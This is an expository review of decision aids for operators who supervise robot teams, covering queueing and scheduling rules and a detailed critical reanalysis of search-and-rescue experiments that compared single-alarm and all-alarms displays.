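# Decision aids that show an operator only the top-priority alarm

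## Why the order in which an operator answers alarms matters

In supervisory control, one person oversees machines that act on their own and steps in when one needs help. The machines may be search robots, delivery vehicles or the pumps and valves of a refinery, and several may raise alarms at once. Designers have built decision aids for this situation. An all-alarms display shows every current alarm and lets the operator choose. Some displays also recommend which alarm to take next. A single-alarm display shows the alarm that a rule ranks first and hides the others until the operator has dealt with it.

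One reason to give each operator many robots is to save money. When Mau and Dolan argued in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* for scheduling the operator's work, NASA was spending more than $40 million a year on salaries to run two Mars rovers. *Attune* (2026), a paper on how robot operators divide their attention, reports that remote operators of pavement delivery robots and similar machines now either watch camera feeds continuously or wait for alerts and respond to them. The more robots each operator has, the more often two of them will need the operator at the same time.

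### One operator, several robots

When a robot searching an office building by itself jams against a desk, the operator selects it, uses the camera and the map to work out where it is and which way it faces, steers it free and lets it continue. Interaction time is how long the operator works with one robot before leaving it. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, include the time spent getting oriented to the robot's situation, deciding what it should do, and entering the command. A good part of the interaction may therefore pass before the robot moves.

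Neglect time has two slightly different meanings in the literature. Crandall and Cummings define it as the average time a robot can go unattended before its expected performance falls below a set threshold. Experimenters also use the term for how long operators actually left their robots alone, and in that sense a high figure can mean that an operator forgot a robot.

Dividing average neglect time by average interaction time and adding one gives a rough limit on team size. A robot that runs for 150 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help would allow a team of six. Mau and Dolan object that this formula uses only averages, while real robots fail early, late and at the same time as one another. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, also gives only an average. It estimates that ten robots sharing one operator would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of the operator's time, depending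 on the task. The paper extrapolates from measurements on a single robot and notes that such averages put no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Harchol-Balter and Scully explain in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners* that a server busy only a fifth of the time can still leave jobs waiting for long periods if the jobs vary a lot in length or arrive in bursts. Short jobs then wait behind long ones. Changing the order in which jobs are served is one of the easier ways to shorten these waits.

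### Requests as jobs in a queue

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (2014), Lewis, Chien and colleagues described a robot team of this sort as a queuing system, in which the operator is the server and the robots' requests for help are the jobs. Several decades of scheduling theory can therefore be applied to it, and two rules from that theory recur in the experiments. Under first in, first out (FIFO), the operator handles requests in order of arrival, while under shortest job first (SJF), the operator next handles the request expected to take the least time.

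Suppose three robots fail together and their repairs will take 20, 40 and 90 seconds. The operator has 150 seconds of work in any order. If the operator does the shortest repair first, the robots are back at work after 20, 60 and 150 seconds, for a total of 230 robot-seconds of downtime (Mau and Dolan define downtime as waiting plus repair). If the operator does the longest first, they are back after 90, 130 and 150 seconds, for a total of 370. Picking at random would average 300. Longest-first produces more downtime because the other two robots wait through the entire 90-second repair.

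That calculation weights every robot's time equally. If the robot with the 40-second repair carries the team's only thermal camera, and each second of its absence therefore counts four times as much, repairing the robots shortest first gives a weighted total of 20 + (4 × 60) + 150 = 410. Moving the camera robot to the front reduces the total to (4 × 40) + 60 + 150 = 370.

| Order of repairs | Robots back at work after | Downtime, all robots equal | Downtime, 40-second robot counted four times |
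|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 90 (shortest first) | 20, 60, 150 s | 230 | 410 |
| 40, 20, 90 (cost over time) | 40, 60, 150 s | 250 | 370 |
| 90, 40, 20 (longest first) | 90, 130, 150 s | 370 | 760 |

The general rule is to divide each job's loss per second of delay by its repair time and serve the highest result first. Here the three scores are 1/20, 4/40 and 1/90, so the camera robot goes first. Comparing the two possible orders for a pair of neighbouring jobs shows why the rule works. If the robot with the 20-second repair goes before the camera robot, the camera robot waits 20 more seconds and loses 4 per second, for a total of 80. If the camera robot goes before the other robot, the other robot waits 40 more seconds and loses 1 per second, for a total of 40. Putting the camera robot first therefore saves 40. Any order that breaks the rule contains a pair of neighbouring jobs that can be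 swapped to reduce the total loss.

Queueing theorists call this the cµ-rule, and scheduling theorists call it Smith's rule. It minimises the weighted total on a single server when all jobs are present at the start. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) restates this result, then examines what happens when the predicted processing times are wrong. Shortest job first is the special case in which all jobs have equal weight.

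"Top priority" therefore has no meaning until somebody chooses an aim. Shortest job first keeps total downtime low. The cost-over-time rule keeps weighted total downtime low, but somebody must supply the weights. According to Mau and Dolan, FIFO minimises the longest downtime for any one robot. An operator with a full list can switch between these aims during a shift, whereas a single-alarm display has one of them built in.

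### How far the optimality of shortest job first reaches

SJF shortens the average wait, but it doesn't raise long-run throughput, the number of jobs finished per unit of time, if requests arrive independently of what the operator does and the operator can keep up with them. Jobs then leave at the rate they arrive, so ten requests an hour means ten repairs an hour, in any order. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter call this an open system in *Open Versus Closed*. Lewis and colleagues' claim that SJF is a provably optimal policy for maximising throughput therefore needs some care.

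A robot team is closer to what Schroeder and colleagues call a closed system, where new jobs appear only after old ones finish, because a stalled robot can't fail again until somebody repairs it. The order of repairs can change how much the team gets done, since a robot that returns sooner works more. It's less clear that the change is large, especially in a team of six or eight robots, where only a few jobs can be waiting at once. Harchol-Balter and Scully point out that favouring short jobs affects delay far less in closed systems, because a limit on the number of jobs also limits how many short ones can pile up behind a long one.

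A fixed ranking may not be the right kind of rule. In *Scheduling a repairman in a finite source system*, Koole and Vrijenhoek (1996) studied one repairman and a set of machines that break down and are repaired at different rates. They found a condition under which a simple priority list gives the lowest average cost, and gave a counterexample showing that, without this condition, there may be no optimal list.

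Repair times must also be known in advance, and they rarely are for a robot behind a closed door. Ayalon and Cohen showed that if each true time lies between the estimate and α times the estimate, the cost-over-time order on a single server can have a total cost up to √α times that of the best possible schedule. Estimates that are off by up to a factor of two in either direction correspond to α = 4, so the worst case is double the optimum. No deterministic rule that runs each job to completion can guarantee a better ratio, even when α is known. That seems a fairly mild penalty for a large error, though the result covers only jobs that are all waiting at the start.

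When requests arrive one by one, the operator must also decide whether to abandon the current repair for a new one. In an example from Mau and Dolan, a 10-unit repair begins at time 0 and a 7-unit request arrives at time 2. Finishing the first repair gives 25 units of total downtime, while switching gives 26 if the abandoned repair has to start again from scratch. In their two-robot case, switching reduces total downtime only when the new job is shorter than the current one by more than twice the time between the two arrivals.

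The usual worry about a strict shortest-first rule is that long jobs can wait indefinitely, as the 90-second robot would if 20-second requests kept coming. Harchol-Balter and Scully think that practitioners overrate this danger, and say that long jobs do not suffer unfairly so long as the server is not too busy. But an operator facing a burst of failures is a server that is too busy, so this reassurance is weakest when designers most want the aid.

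The swap argument above also relies on the assumption that a 40-second job takes 40 seconds whatever the operator did before it. But people lose time or accuracy when they change from one task to another, a loss that psychologists call a switch cost and have measured in the laboratory. Crandall and Cummings list two further losses that a table of repair times leaves out: the time an operator takes to decide which robot to deal with next, and the time a robot spends in trouble because the operator has lost track of it. If two stuck robots are in the same corridor, repairing them one after the other may be quicker than their listed repair times imply.

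The best choice can also depend on the rest of the queue. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled one person who answers questions from several AI agents, each of which may also find its answer by searching old records. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a minor task C that only the person can resolve is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because A's search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. Wang and colleagues prove that no score computed from each task alone always puts the right question first. Such a score does work when every question needs the person, takes equally long to answer and holds up an agent with nothing else to do.

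### Four designs, and what each takes away

The displays in this field differ in what they show and in who decides.

| Design | What the operator sees of the failures | Who picks the next robot |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | Only what the operator notices on map and cameras | Operator |
| All alarms | Every current alarm | Operator |
| All alarms, one recommended | Every current alarm, with one marked | Operator, with advice |
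| One alarm only | The alarm that the rule ranks first | System |

A system advises when it recommends a choice that the operator may decline. An operator who declines overrides the system. The system dictates when it makes the choice itself or leaves the operator no practical way to choose otherwise.

In the interface that Lewis and colleagues used, the version with all alarms on had a panel with one tile per robot, green for normal and yellow for trouble. In the single-alarm version, the panel showed one failed robot at a time, and the next alarm came up only after the operator had resolved the current one. A button marked "Dead" let the operator dismiss a robot that was beyond recovery so that it would not block the panel. The camera pictures and the map stayed on the screen. Lewis, Chien and colleagues note in a companion paper, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for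 Control of Multiple Robots*, that operators remained free to select robots for the search itself as well as for repairs. The panel therefore dictated the order of repairs only in practice, since an operator could still look for another broken robot by eye but would then be doing the monitoring that the alarms were there to replace.

A single-alarm display can take away two separate things that are easily confused. One is information about the other machines. The panel no longer shows that three more robots are down, or that one of them is next door. This affects situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the machines are doing, where they are and what comes next. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drone fleets, divides situation awareness into perceiving the relevant elements, understanding them and anticipating their future state, and hiding an alarm impairs all three.

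A display that shows only the top-priority alarm deprives the operator of information about the other alarms and of the freedom to choose which to answer first. An operator might want to finish reading a camera image before turning to a repair, or to take two similar faults in a row, and a dictated order allows neither. The two losses can occur separately. A system could list every alarm but unlock only the top one, which would keep the information and remove the choice. It could also show one alarm with a "skip" button, which would hide the queue but leave some choice. An experiment that compares only the all-alarms and single-alarm displays changes both at once, so a difference in performance can't by itself show which loss was responsible.

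### The attention scheduling hypothesis

An order that is good in theory helps only if operators can follow it with little extra effort. Lewis and colleagues called this assumption the attention scheduling hypothesis, the claim that a system can direct an operator's attention to a chosen machine "without loss of cognitive efficiency". They tested it on search-and-rescue robots. The hypothesis predicts that when all repairs are equally hard, operators who get one alarm at a time should do as well as operators who see them all, because the order is irrelevant. When repairs differ in difficulty, operators on a shortest-first display should do better, unless the others already pick the short jobs.

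The hypothesis assumes that the operator will spend less time monitoring, because robots report their own failures, and less time deciding, because the rule has already ranked those failures. A display of all alarms would save most of the same monitoring time, but the single-alarm display also spares the operator from reading the list and choosing. Researchers often look for that benefit with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that rates perceived workload on six scales, including frustration. People answer it from memory, and *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) calls it widely accepted but necessarily retrospective.

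The example of the three broken robots can be used to estimate how much delay would cancel the gain from dictating the order of repairs. If each choice takes the operator five seconds, the first holds up three robots and the second holds up two, so choosing adds 25 robot-seconds of waiting. The last robot requires no choice. Repairing the shortest first also saves 70 robot-seconds compared with random picking, so dictating the order could save up to 95. But if operators need 16 extra seconds to find their bearings at each robot they did not pick themselves, the first delay holds up three robots, the second two and the third one. This adds 96 robot-seconds, which cancels the gain. If the operator already takes the quick repairs first, dictating the order can save only the 25 robot-seconds of choosing, and a little over four extra seconds per repair would cancel that.

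## Search-and-rescue robots with one alarm or all alarms shown

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran two experiments that bear on whether these aids have such a drawback. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) reported Experiment I, which compared operators who had no alarms, all alarms, or "a decision aid that limits operator workload by showing only the top alarm". *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) reported Experiment II, in which some repairs took longer than others. In 2014, Lewis and colleagues analysed both experiments together in two papers and judged single-alarm displays less favourably than the team had in 2012.

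### The search task and the alarm panel

Operators looked for victims in a simulated office building full of desks and chairs. Each robot drove itself along a preset chain of waypoints until it reached a failure point, where it stopped. The operator then had to steer it by hand to the next waypoint, where it resumed driving itself. Every path had the same length and the same number of victims and failures. Between sessions, the researchers rotated the map and changed where the robots entered to limit how much operators could benefit from having seen the building before.

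The main task was to mark victims on a map. When operators noticed a victim in one of the small camera pictures at the top of the screen, they selected that robot to open a larger picture, then found the robot on the map by its colour or number. They had to work out which way the robot and its camera were facing, sometimes by driving it a little to see which way it moved. They could then estimate where the victim was and check that nobody had already marked it. The alarms covered only robot failures, so operators in every condition had to keep watching the cameras for victims.

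The operators' second task was to free failed robots, and the experiments varied only the help they got with it. Some operators had the panel that showed all alarms. Others had the single-alarm panel, where pressing "Dead" permanently removed a robot from the queue. The rest had no alarm panel and had to notice failures from the map and the camera images.

Operators with a single-alarm panel could still spot a second failed robot in the camera pictures and select it by clicking on its picture. The attention this took probably depended on the fault. Operators could see a frozen picture or a stationary map marker just by looking, but they could notice that a robot was responding to commands two or three seconds late only when they tried to drive it.

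### Experiment I: six robots and equally hard failures

Lewis and colleagues recruited 31 people from the University of Pittsburgh community, none of whom had controlled robots before, and lost one person's data in a system crash. After 15 minutes of training, each of the remaining 30 supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions: one without alarms, one with all alarms shown, and one with alarms shown one at a time in first-in, first-out (FIFO) order. They filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each session. All repairs were equally hard, so the attention scheduling hypothesis predicted equal performance with FIFO and all alarms.

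The conditions did not differ significantly on the outcomes a rescue service would care about most, which were the area searched (p = .490) and the number of victims found (p = .592). Operators' workload scores did not differ significantly either (p = .121), although the stated purpose of showing only the top alarm was to limit workload.

These null results are a little hard to interpret. An overall test of three conditions on 30 people normally has 2 and 58 degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of conditions and people compared, but Lewis and colleagues report 1 and 29. Those figures could come from a very strict statistical correction or from comparing the no-alarm condition with the two alarm displays combined. If they come from the combined comparison, the tests did not compare showing all alarms with showing one.

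The differences appeared in how operators worked:

| Measure, in seconds | No alarms | One alarm, FIFO | All alarms | Pairs reported as different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim delay | 1,559 | 1,548 | 1,303 | All alarms and FIFO (p = .041); all alarms and none (p = .025) |
| Fault detection | 1,210 | 1,120 | 933 | All alarms and none (p = .021) |
| Neglect time | 1,629 | 1,887 | 1,741 | FIFO and none (p = .033) |
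| Time to mark a victim | 14.9 | 16.0 | 17.6 | All alarms and none (p = .025) |

A session lasted only 900 seconds, so the larger figures must be totals over several victims or robots. Victim delay is the time from a victim's first appearance on a robot's camera until the operator selects that robot. It was 245 seconds (about 16%) shorter with all alarms shown than with FIFO. This is the clearest evidence in Experiment I against the hypothesis, but the estimate is not very precise. The standard deviation Lewis and colleagues report for the comparison, 614 seconds, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 474 seconds.

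It is unclear why hiding robot failures made people slower to respond to victims. Perhaps operators who knew that the panel hid failures kept looking for them by eye, and so had little more time for victims than operators without any alarms. Victim delays in those two conditions were almost identical, which fits this explanation. The way delays were measured may also have contributed. The delay for a victim ended when the operator selected the robot for any reason, so an operator who quickly selected a failed robot would also have ended the delay for any victim on its camera.

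Fault detection time runs from a failure until the operator selects the failed robot. Operators were 277 seconds faster with all alarms than with none. They were 187 seconds faster with all alarms than with FIFO, but the researchers report no significant difference for that pair. If operators varied about as much as they did in the comparison with no alarms, the p-value for the FIFO comparison would be near .10. Some of the 187-second gap might come from how the displays work. With all alarms, an operator can click on a newly failed robot during another repair, which ends its detection time. The FIFO panel doesn't show that robot until the current repair is finished.

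Time to mark a victim, measured from selecting the robot, showed the opposite pattern. Operators with all alarms were the slowest and those with no alarms the fastest. Lewis and colleagues treat this time as an indicator of situation awareness, because an operator must get oriented before placing a mark. If the indicator is valid, monitoring the robots by eye gave operators a better grasp of where they were than a full list of alarms did.

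### Experiment II: eight robots and failures of unequal length

In Experiment I, all orders were equally good, so dictating one could not help and might do harm. For Experiment II, the researchers introduced four kinds of failure, taken from records of common faults in the Pioneer P3-AT, the robot they were simulating. A robot could get stuck on an obstacle, lose its camera picture, respond to steering after a delay of two or three seconds, or stop updating its position on the map. The map failure took longest to repair because operators steered mainly by comparing the robot's position on the map with the next waypoint.

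The ranking of repairs came from a pretest in which ten people each repaired one designated robot at a time, to exclude delays from switching attention between robots. The pretest therefore isolated repair time, but the SJF display's ranking didn't account for switching delays. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, a talk on the team's work, classed both stuck robots and lost cameras as short repairs, so the rule ranked only three lengths of repair.

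Thirty new participants practised handling each kind of failure and then supervised eight robots in three 15-minute sessions, one with all alarms shown, one with FIFO and one with SJF. The researchers told them that finding victims came first. This time the researchers expected SJF to do best, with all alarms second if operators who could choose freely made better choices than FIFO.

| Measure | All alarms | One alarm, SJF | One alarm, FIFO | Overall p |
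|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 | .006 |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 | < .001 |
| False marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 | .014 |
| Time to mark victims, in seconds | 389 | 478 | 583 | .011 |
| Distance travelled, in metres | 321 | 310 | 293 | .186 |

The number of victims found again did not differ (p = .896). With all alarms shown, the average operator completed a repair about every 51 seconds and finished two more repairs per session than with FIFO. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the display, because FIFO also put the repairs in a poor order, sometimes making operators do a long repair while short ones waited.

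Comparing SJF with FIFO isolates the effect of order better, since both used the same panel. SJF operators resolved 1.3 more failures, a difference that just misses significance (p = .057). Even this may overstate the benefit of the order, because if a session ends with several robots still waiting, an operator who followed SJF will have left the long repairs for last and so have a higher count for the same amount of work. Lewis and colleagues also point out that SJF tends to put similar failures next to each other, so operators could reuse a procedure. Some of the advantage might come from this grouping rather than from shorter waits.

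The all-alarms display did clearly worst on only one performance measure, missed victims. Operators overlooked or left unmarked 15 victims who had appeared on a camera, compared with 13 under SJF and 11 under FIFO. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing among failed robots took attention away from the cameras. Part of the difference may simply be that robots returned to work sooner and so passed more victims. Every victim who appears on camera is either marked or missed, so if operators marked equal numbers, about four more victims must have appeared with all alarms than with FIFO. The robots did travel 28 metres farther with all alarms, but the difference wasn't significant, and whether so short a distance could account for four extra victims depends on how closely the researchers had placed them.

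Operators with all alarms made fewer false marks (marks more than two metres from any victim, or repeat marks for the same victim). They also took the least time to mark victims. The times in the table are presumably totals for a session, since the averages in Experiment I were under 20 seconds. In Experiment I, however, operators with all alarms were slower than those with FIFO, though not significantly. Marking time is therefore less consistent evidence of better situation awareness than the 2014 discussion implies.

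### More frustration with the freer display

The full NASA-TLX workload score again showed no advantage for any display. The researchers also analyzed the frustration scale separately to examine the effects of what they called highly prescriptive aiding, apparently because they thought operators might resent being told which robot to repair. Operators who saw all alarms reported more frustration than those using SJF (p = .004) or FIFO (p = .038), and the overall difference among displays was significant (p = .009).

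Correcting for the questionnaire's six scales would lower the significance threshold from .05 to about .008, which the overall result narrowly misses. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that these operators did worse with single alarms because they disliked being directed. Perhaps a list of broken robots is unpleasant to look at, especially for someone who has to choose between them while searching for victims. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, later predicted more frustration with all alarms, reasoning that such a display gives no clear guidance.

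The participants were also paid novices who had about 20 minutes of training and used each display for 15 minutes. They had no working habits for the aid to disrupt, and they could use the camera pictures to work around it. A professional with years of experience could react differently, and the frustration scores from this experiment don't show whether they would.

### Which differences survive a stricter test

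Lewis and colleagues tested seven measures in Experiment I and eleven in Experiment II. Three conditions allow three pairwise comparisons per measure, or 54 in total. If the displays made no difference, we would expect two or three of these to fall below p = .05 by chance. The researchers report 14, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some individual results. The 2014 papers mention no correction for the number of comparisons.

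A fairly lenient correction, for only the three comparisons within each measure, lowers the significance threshold to about .017. None of the five pairwise differences in Experiment I meets it. For time to mark a victim, the overall test was not significant (p = .212), yet the researchers still compared pairs and counted the difference between all alarms and no alarms as a finding.

Experiment II's results are more robust. Seven of its nine significant pairwise differences pass the same threshold, including all three for missed victims and the advantage of all alarms over FIFO in failures resolved (p = .003) and time to mark (p = .002). The researchers also found a significant overall result before comparing pairs. With exactly three conditions, this procedure gives reasonable protection against false positives within a measure, so the two remaining differences are also defensible.

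The summary tables in the two 2014 papers are less reliable than the results they summarise. Lewis and colleagues introduce the table in the companion paper as a list of effects significant at p < .05, but it includes the advantage of SJF over FIFO in failures resolved (p = .057) and the advantage of all alarms over SJF in time to mark (p = .061). In the text they call the second difference marginal. A reader who relied on the table would conclude that seeing all the alarms gave operators better situation awareness than SJF did, which the data don't quite support.

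Both tables also appear to contain an error. They list operators in Experiment I as marking victims faster with all alarms than with none, but the reported times are 17.6 seconds with all alarms and 14.9 seconds with none. The column that combines the two experiments repeats the reversed result, so marking appears faster with all alarms than in every other condition. With this corrected, the two experiments have no common finding about time to mark, apart from the advantage over FIFO in Experiment II.

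Showing all alarms was significantly better than FIFO on victim delay in Experiment I, and on repairs, false marks and time to mark in Experiment II. FIFO was significantly better on missed victims and frustration. All alarms and SJF differed significantly only on missed victims (p = .006) and frustration, and SJF was better on both.

### Two conclusions from the same experiment

In 2012 Chien and colleagues concluded from Experiment II that operator attention "can be effectively scheduled". They argued that SJF did not differ significantly from the best condition on any measure except missed victims, where it came in the middle, while the all-alarms and FIFO conditions each came last on at least one measure. In 2014 Lewis and colleagues, mostly the same people, wrote that the two experiments together "fail to confirm the attention scheduling hypothesis".

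Most of the disagreement comes from judging SJF by different standards. The 2012 conclusion requires only that operators with SJF do about as well as other operators. The hypothesis requires SJF to win in Experiment II and FIFO to tie with all alarms in Experiment I, and neither happened. Lewis and colleagues went further in 2014, writing that both the FIFO and SJF displays reduced cognitive efficiency, as shown by poorer performance in direct comparisons. There is decent evidence of this for FIFO, but SJF did not do significantly worse than all alarms on any measure.

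The lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that the two conditions are equal. Operators completed 0.8 more repairs with all alarms shown than with SJF, and an experiment with 30 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

According to Sycara, operators with a free choice did not take the shortest repairs first, so the tie needs another explanation. Either the better order helped little with so few robots waiting, or operators gained enough from choosing for themselves, or from seeing the whole list, to make up for their worse order. Sycara concluded in 2016 that attention can be scheduled and that doing so improved performance, though less than predicted. That seems fair for SJF compared with FIFO, if one accepts p = .057, but too generous for SJF compared with showing all alarms.

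The experiments neither confirmed nor refuted the attention scheduling hypothesis. Operators appear to have done worse when they had to follow an arbitrary order. Having to follow a good order did them no detectable harm, but it did not bring the predicted gain. Lewis and colleagues thought a good order might still help under stress or when choosing among robots was harder, since people tend to defer to automation when they are overloaded, but neither experiment varied the pressure on the operator.

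The more optimistic reading has had some influence on later work. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) cite the 2012 paper as showing that scheduling an operator's attention can make control of several robots more efficient, but they cite neither of the 2014 papers. They present a method for choosing which robots an operator should drive and in what order, and test it in numerical simulations without human operators. Their model gives each task a fixed duration, regardless of what the operator was doing before. On small and medium problems, the robots finished their missions 6 to 10% sooner with this method than with a naive rule. The human-driven tasks lasted between 10 and 20 time units, so one or two extra units for each switch between tasks could cancel much of that gain.

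### Distances between robots and the loss of choice

Lewis and colleagues proposed two explanations for why directed operators had done worse than predicted. One, drawn from Kirlik's work on disuse, was that operators left the aid unused because its alarms conflicted with what they intended to do. Neither 2014 paper reports how often people with a single-alarm panel passed over the robot it showed, which would be the most direct check of this explanation.

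Lewis and colleagues' other explanation was what they called a lack of volition. An operator who has to take the next alarm may have to switch at a bad moment and start again in an unfamiliar part of the building. The researchers drew on laboratory studies of switch costs but did not measure them in their own operators.

The researchers could test part of this idea with data they already had. If forced jumps to distant robots caused the trouble, operators with FIFO or SJF should have jumped farther between successive robots than operators who chose for themselves. In the companion paper, Lewis and colleagues therefore calculated the straight-line distance between each robot an operator selected and the previous one. They assumed that robots close together would share landmarks, which would help the operator get oriented.

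In Experiment I the average distance was 21.4 without alarms, 22.7 with FIFO and 23.1 with all alarms. Operators jumped farther with either alarm display than without one, presumably because an alarm can come from any part of the building. FIFO and all alarms did not differ significantly (p = .457), and the slightly greater distance with all alarms was the opposite of what the explanation predicts. In Experiment II the averages were 42.6 with all alarms, 43.0 with SJF and 45.4 with FIFO, which also did not differ significantly (p = .177). Lewis and colleagues concluded that distance could not explain the advantage of the all-alarms display. In the paper's abstract, however, they describe the new data as "indicating" that the closeness of robots may make voluntary switches more effective.

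The original idea may still be right, because the test had limits. The researchers couldn't tell whether an operator had selected a robot to repair it or to mark a victim, so they averaged over all selections and assumed that selections for marking victims were similar in every condition. That assumption is doubtful, because they explained the missed victims by saying that operators divided their attention differently between the two tasks. Straight-line distance is also a rough guide in an office building, where two robots on opposite sides of a wall may share no landmarks.

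Another result is harder to reconcile with long reorientation delays. In Experiment II, the time from selecting a failed robot to completing its repair, which includes getting oriented, did not differ significantly among the three displays (p = .507). If each forced switch had added about 16 seconds, as in the earlier example, the delay would probably have appeared in this measure. A delay of three or four seconds might not have, particularly under SJF, where operators did more of the short repairs.

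With distance mostly ruled out, loss of volition and disuse are the explanations that remain from the 2014 list, but these experiments do not directly support either. Lewis and colleagues also mention that a single-alarm panel shows operators little about the other robots or the general state of the team, so operators must rebuild their situation awareness at each switch. The deficit would then come from missing information rather than lost choice, and neither experiment can separate these two causes. The companion paper describes the source of the deficit as "unsolved".

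## The same comparison with unreliable alarms

In the first two experiments, every failed robot set off an alarm. A real robot with a dead sensor or a lost radio link may stop without raising one, so the operator discovers the failure only by checking. In a third experiment, the researchers left some failures unreported and again compared the all-alarms display with the single-alarm SJF display. Chien, Lewis and colleagues reported the first results in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012), and Chien and colleagues published the full analysis in 2018.

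### Missed failures and false alarms

An alarm system can miss a failure, or it can raise a false alarm for a machine that is working normally. An operator who knows that the system misses failures has to keep checking machines that appear healthy. An operator who has answered several false alarms may start to respond slowly, or check each alarm before acting on it. The third experiment included only misses, so every alarm on the panel was genuine.

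The 48 participants were students with no experience of controlling robots. Each supervised six robots for a single 15-minute session in the same simulated office building. They used one of the two displays, and the alarms reported either 90% or 50% of failures. If the groups were equal, each combination of display and reliability had twelve people. Each robot's route had four failure points, for a total of 24. If the robots reached all of them, two or three failures would go unreported at 90% reliability and twelve at 50%. The researchers warned participants that the alarms were not perfectly reliable.

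This time each person used only one display, so practice with one display could not improve performance with another. But differences between people add noise to every comparison.

### Workload and frustration

At 90% reliability, operators reported a higher workload with all alarms than with a single alarm (p = .010). At 50%, they reported similar workloads with the two displays. The interaction test, which checks whether the difference between displays depended on reliability, gave p = .055. Chien and colleagues call this significant, although it is slightly above the usual threshold of .05.

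Neither earlier experiment found a difference in overall workload, so this is the first sign in the series that a single-alarm display reduces it. Chien and colleagues suggest that the constant colour changes on the all-alarms panel distracted operators, and that SJF saved effort, partly by grouping similar repairs. Another possibility is that operators who saw all the alarms had more to do. At 90% reliability, more victims appeared on their robots' cameras than on those of the single-alarm group (p = .041), and each victim required a decision and a mark on the map.

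In 2012 the researchers had summarised the workload result as operators experiencing more workload when alerts were more frequent. The 2018 analysis supports this only for the all-alarms display. Operators with a single-alarm display and 90% reliability also received frequent alerts, but they saw them one at a time and had the lowest of the four workload scores.

As in Experiment II, frustration was higher with all alarms than with a single alarm at 90% reliability, but this time the difference wasn't significant (p = .062).

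### Why better alarms went with more missed victims

Chien and colleagues predicted that more reliable alarms would improve performance on both tasks. Operators did repair more robots at 90% reliability than at 50% (p = .018), and more victims appeared on the robots' cameras (p = .032). But operators marked a smaller share of these victims (p = .019). The paper also reports, with identical statistics, that they missed a larger share, but this is the same finding.

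The researchers attribute this result to operators giving their attention to repairs. When the panel reported nearly every failure, operators almost always had a robot to fix. Each repaired robot went back to exploring and passed more victims while the operator was busy with the next repair. When the panel failed to report half the failures, more robots stood idle, and operators had fewer alarms to answer and more time to watch the cameras.

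That account is plausible, but marking a lower share of victims doesn't necessarily mean performing worse. Suppose an operator can mark about 20 victims in 15 minutes. If 32 victims appear on the cameras, the operator marks 63% of them. If 40 appear, the operator marks 50%, missing more victims but finding just as many. Chien and colleagues analysed the share and did not report the number marked, so the experiment doesn't show that reliable alarms led a rescue team to find fewer victims.

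The comparison between displays has the same problem. More victims appeared with the display of all alarms than with SJF (p = .024), and the robots covered somewhat more ground (p = .099). The 2018 paper acknowledges that these results contradict the prediction that SJF would do better throughout. The 2012 summary described performance with the two displays as equivalent, yet cited this as confirmation that directing operators' attention can improve performance.

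### What the operators' clicks revealed

To see how people worked with each display, Chien and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to the people's clicks. They sorted the clicks into six kinds: selecting a robot from the alarm panel, selecting it from its camera picture, selecting it from the map, driving it by hand, returning it to automatic driving, and adding or deleting a victim mark.

The model assumes that at each moment the operator is in one of a few states that the researcher cannot observe. Each state makes some clicks likely and others unlikely, and after each click the operator may move to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An algorithm adjusts all these probabilities to make the recorded sequence of clicks as likely as possible. The researchers used a score that penalises complexity to choose the number of states, which was four for each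 combination of display and reliability. They then named each state after its most common click.

| Display and reliability | The four states, by most common click | Typical sequence |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms, 90% | Panel, camera, manual driving, automatic driving | Panel, manual, automatic, then back to the panel |
| All alarms, 50% | The same four | As above, with frequent moves to the cameras |
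| Single alarm, 90% | Camera, manual driving, victim mark, automatic driving | Manual, automatic, camera, often with a victim mark in between |
| Single alarm, 50% | The same four | The same |

When alarms were 90% reliable, operators with the full list picked a robot from the panel, drove it to its next waypoint, returned it to automatic driving and went back to the panel for another. With unreliable alarms, they moved to the camera state 30% of the time after returning a robot to automatic driving. This step was too rare with reliable alarms for the researchers to include in their diagram. Operators with a single alarm mostly selected robots through the cameras at both levels of reliability, and the model of their clicks had no panel state.

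Chien and colleagues present the states as operators' underlying intentions, which seems too strong. In every state, one kind of click made up between 62% and 94% of the total, so each state is nearly equivalent to a kind of click. A simple count of which click followed which would probably have shown much the same pattern. The paper's significance tests also show panel clicks making up a larger share of the panel state at 90% reliability than at 50%, but its fitted values are 62% at 90% reliability and 80% at 50%. The shift towards the cameras is better supported, because the plain counts also show that operators with all alarms made more camera selections when reliability fell (p = .043).

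### Whether the single-alarm display was robust or bypassed

The 2018 paper concludes that SJF gave stable performance whatever the reliability of the alarms. It bases this on the finding that reliability noticeably affected repairs and the share of victims marked among operators with all alarms, but had no significant effect among those with a single alarm. However, if operators hardly used the single-alarm panel, its errors would have had little effect on their performance, and the stability would not show that the display handles unreliable alarms well.

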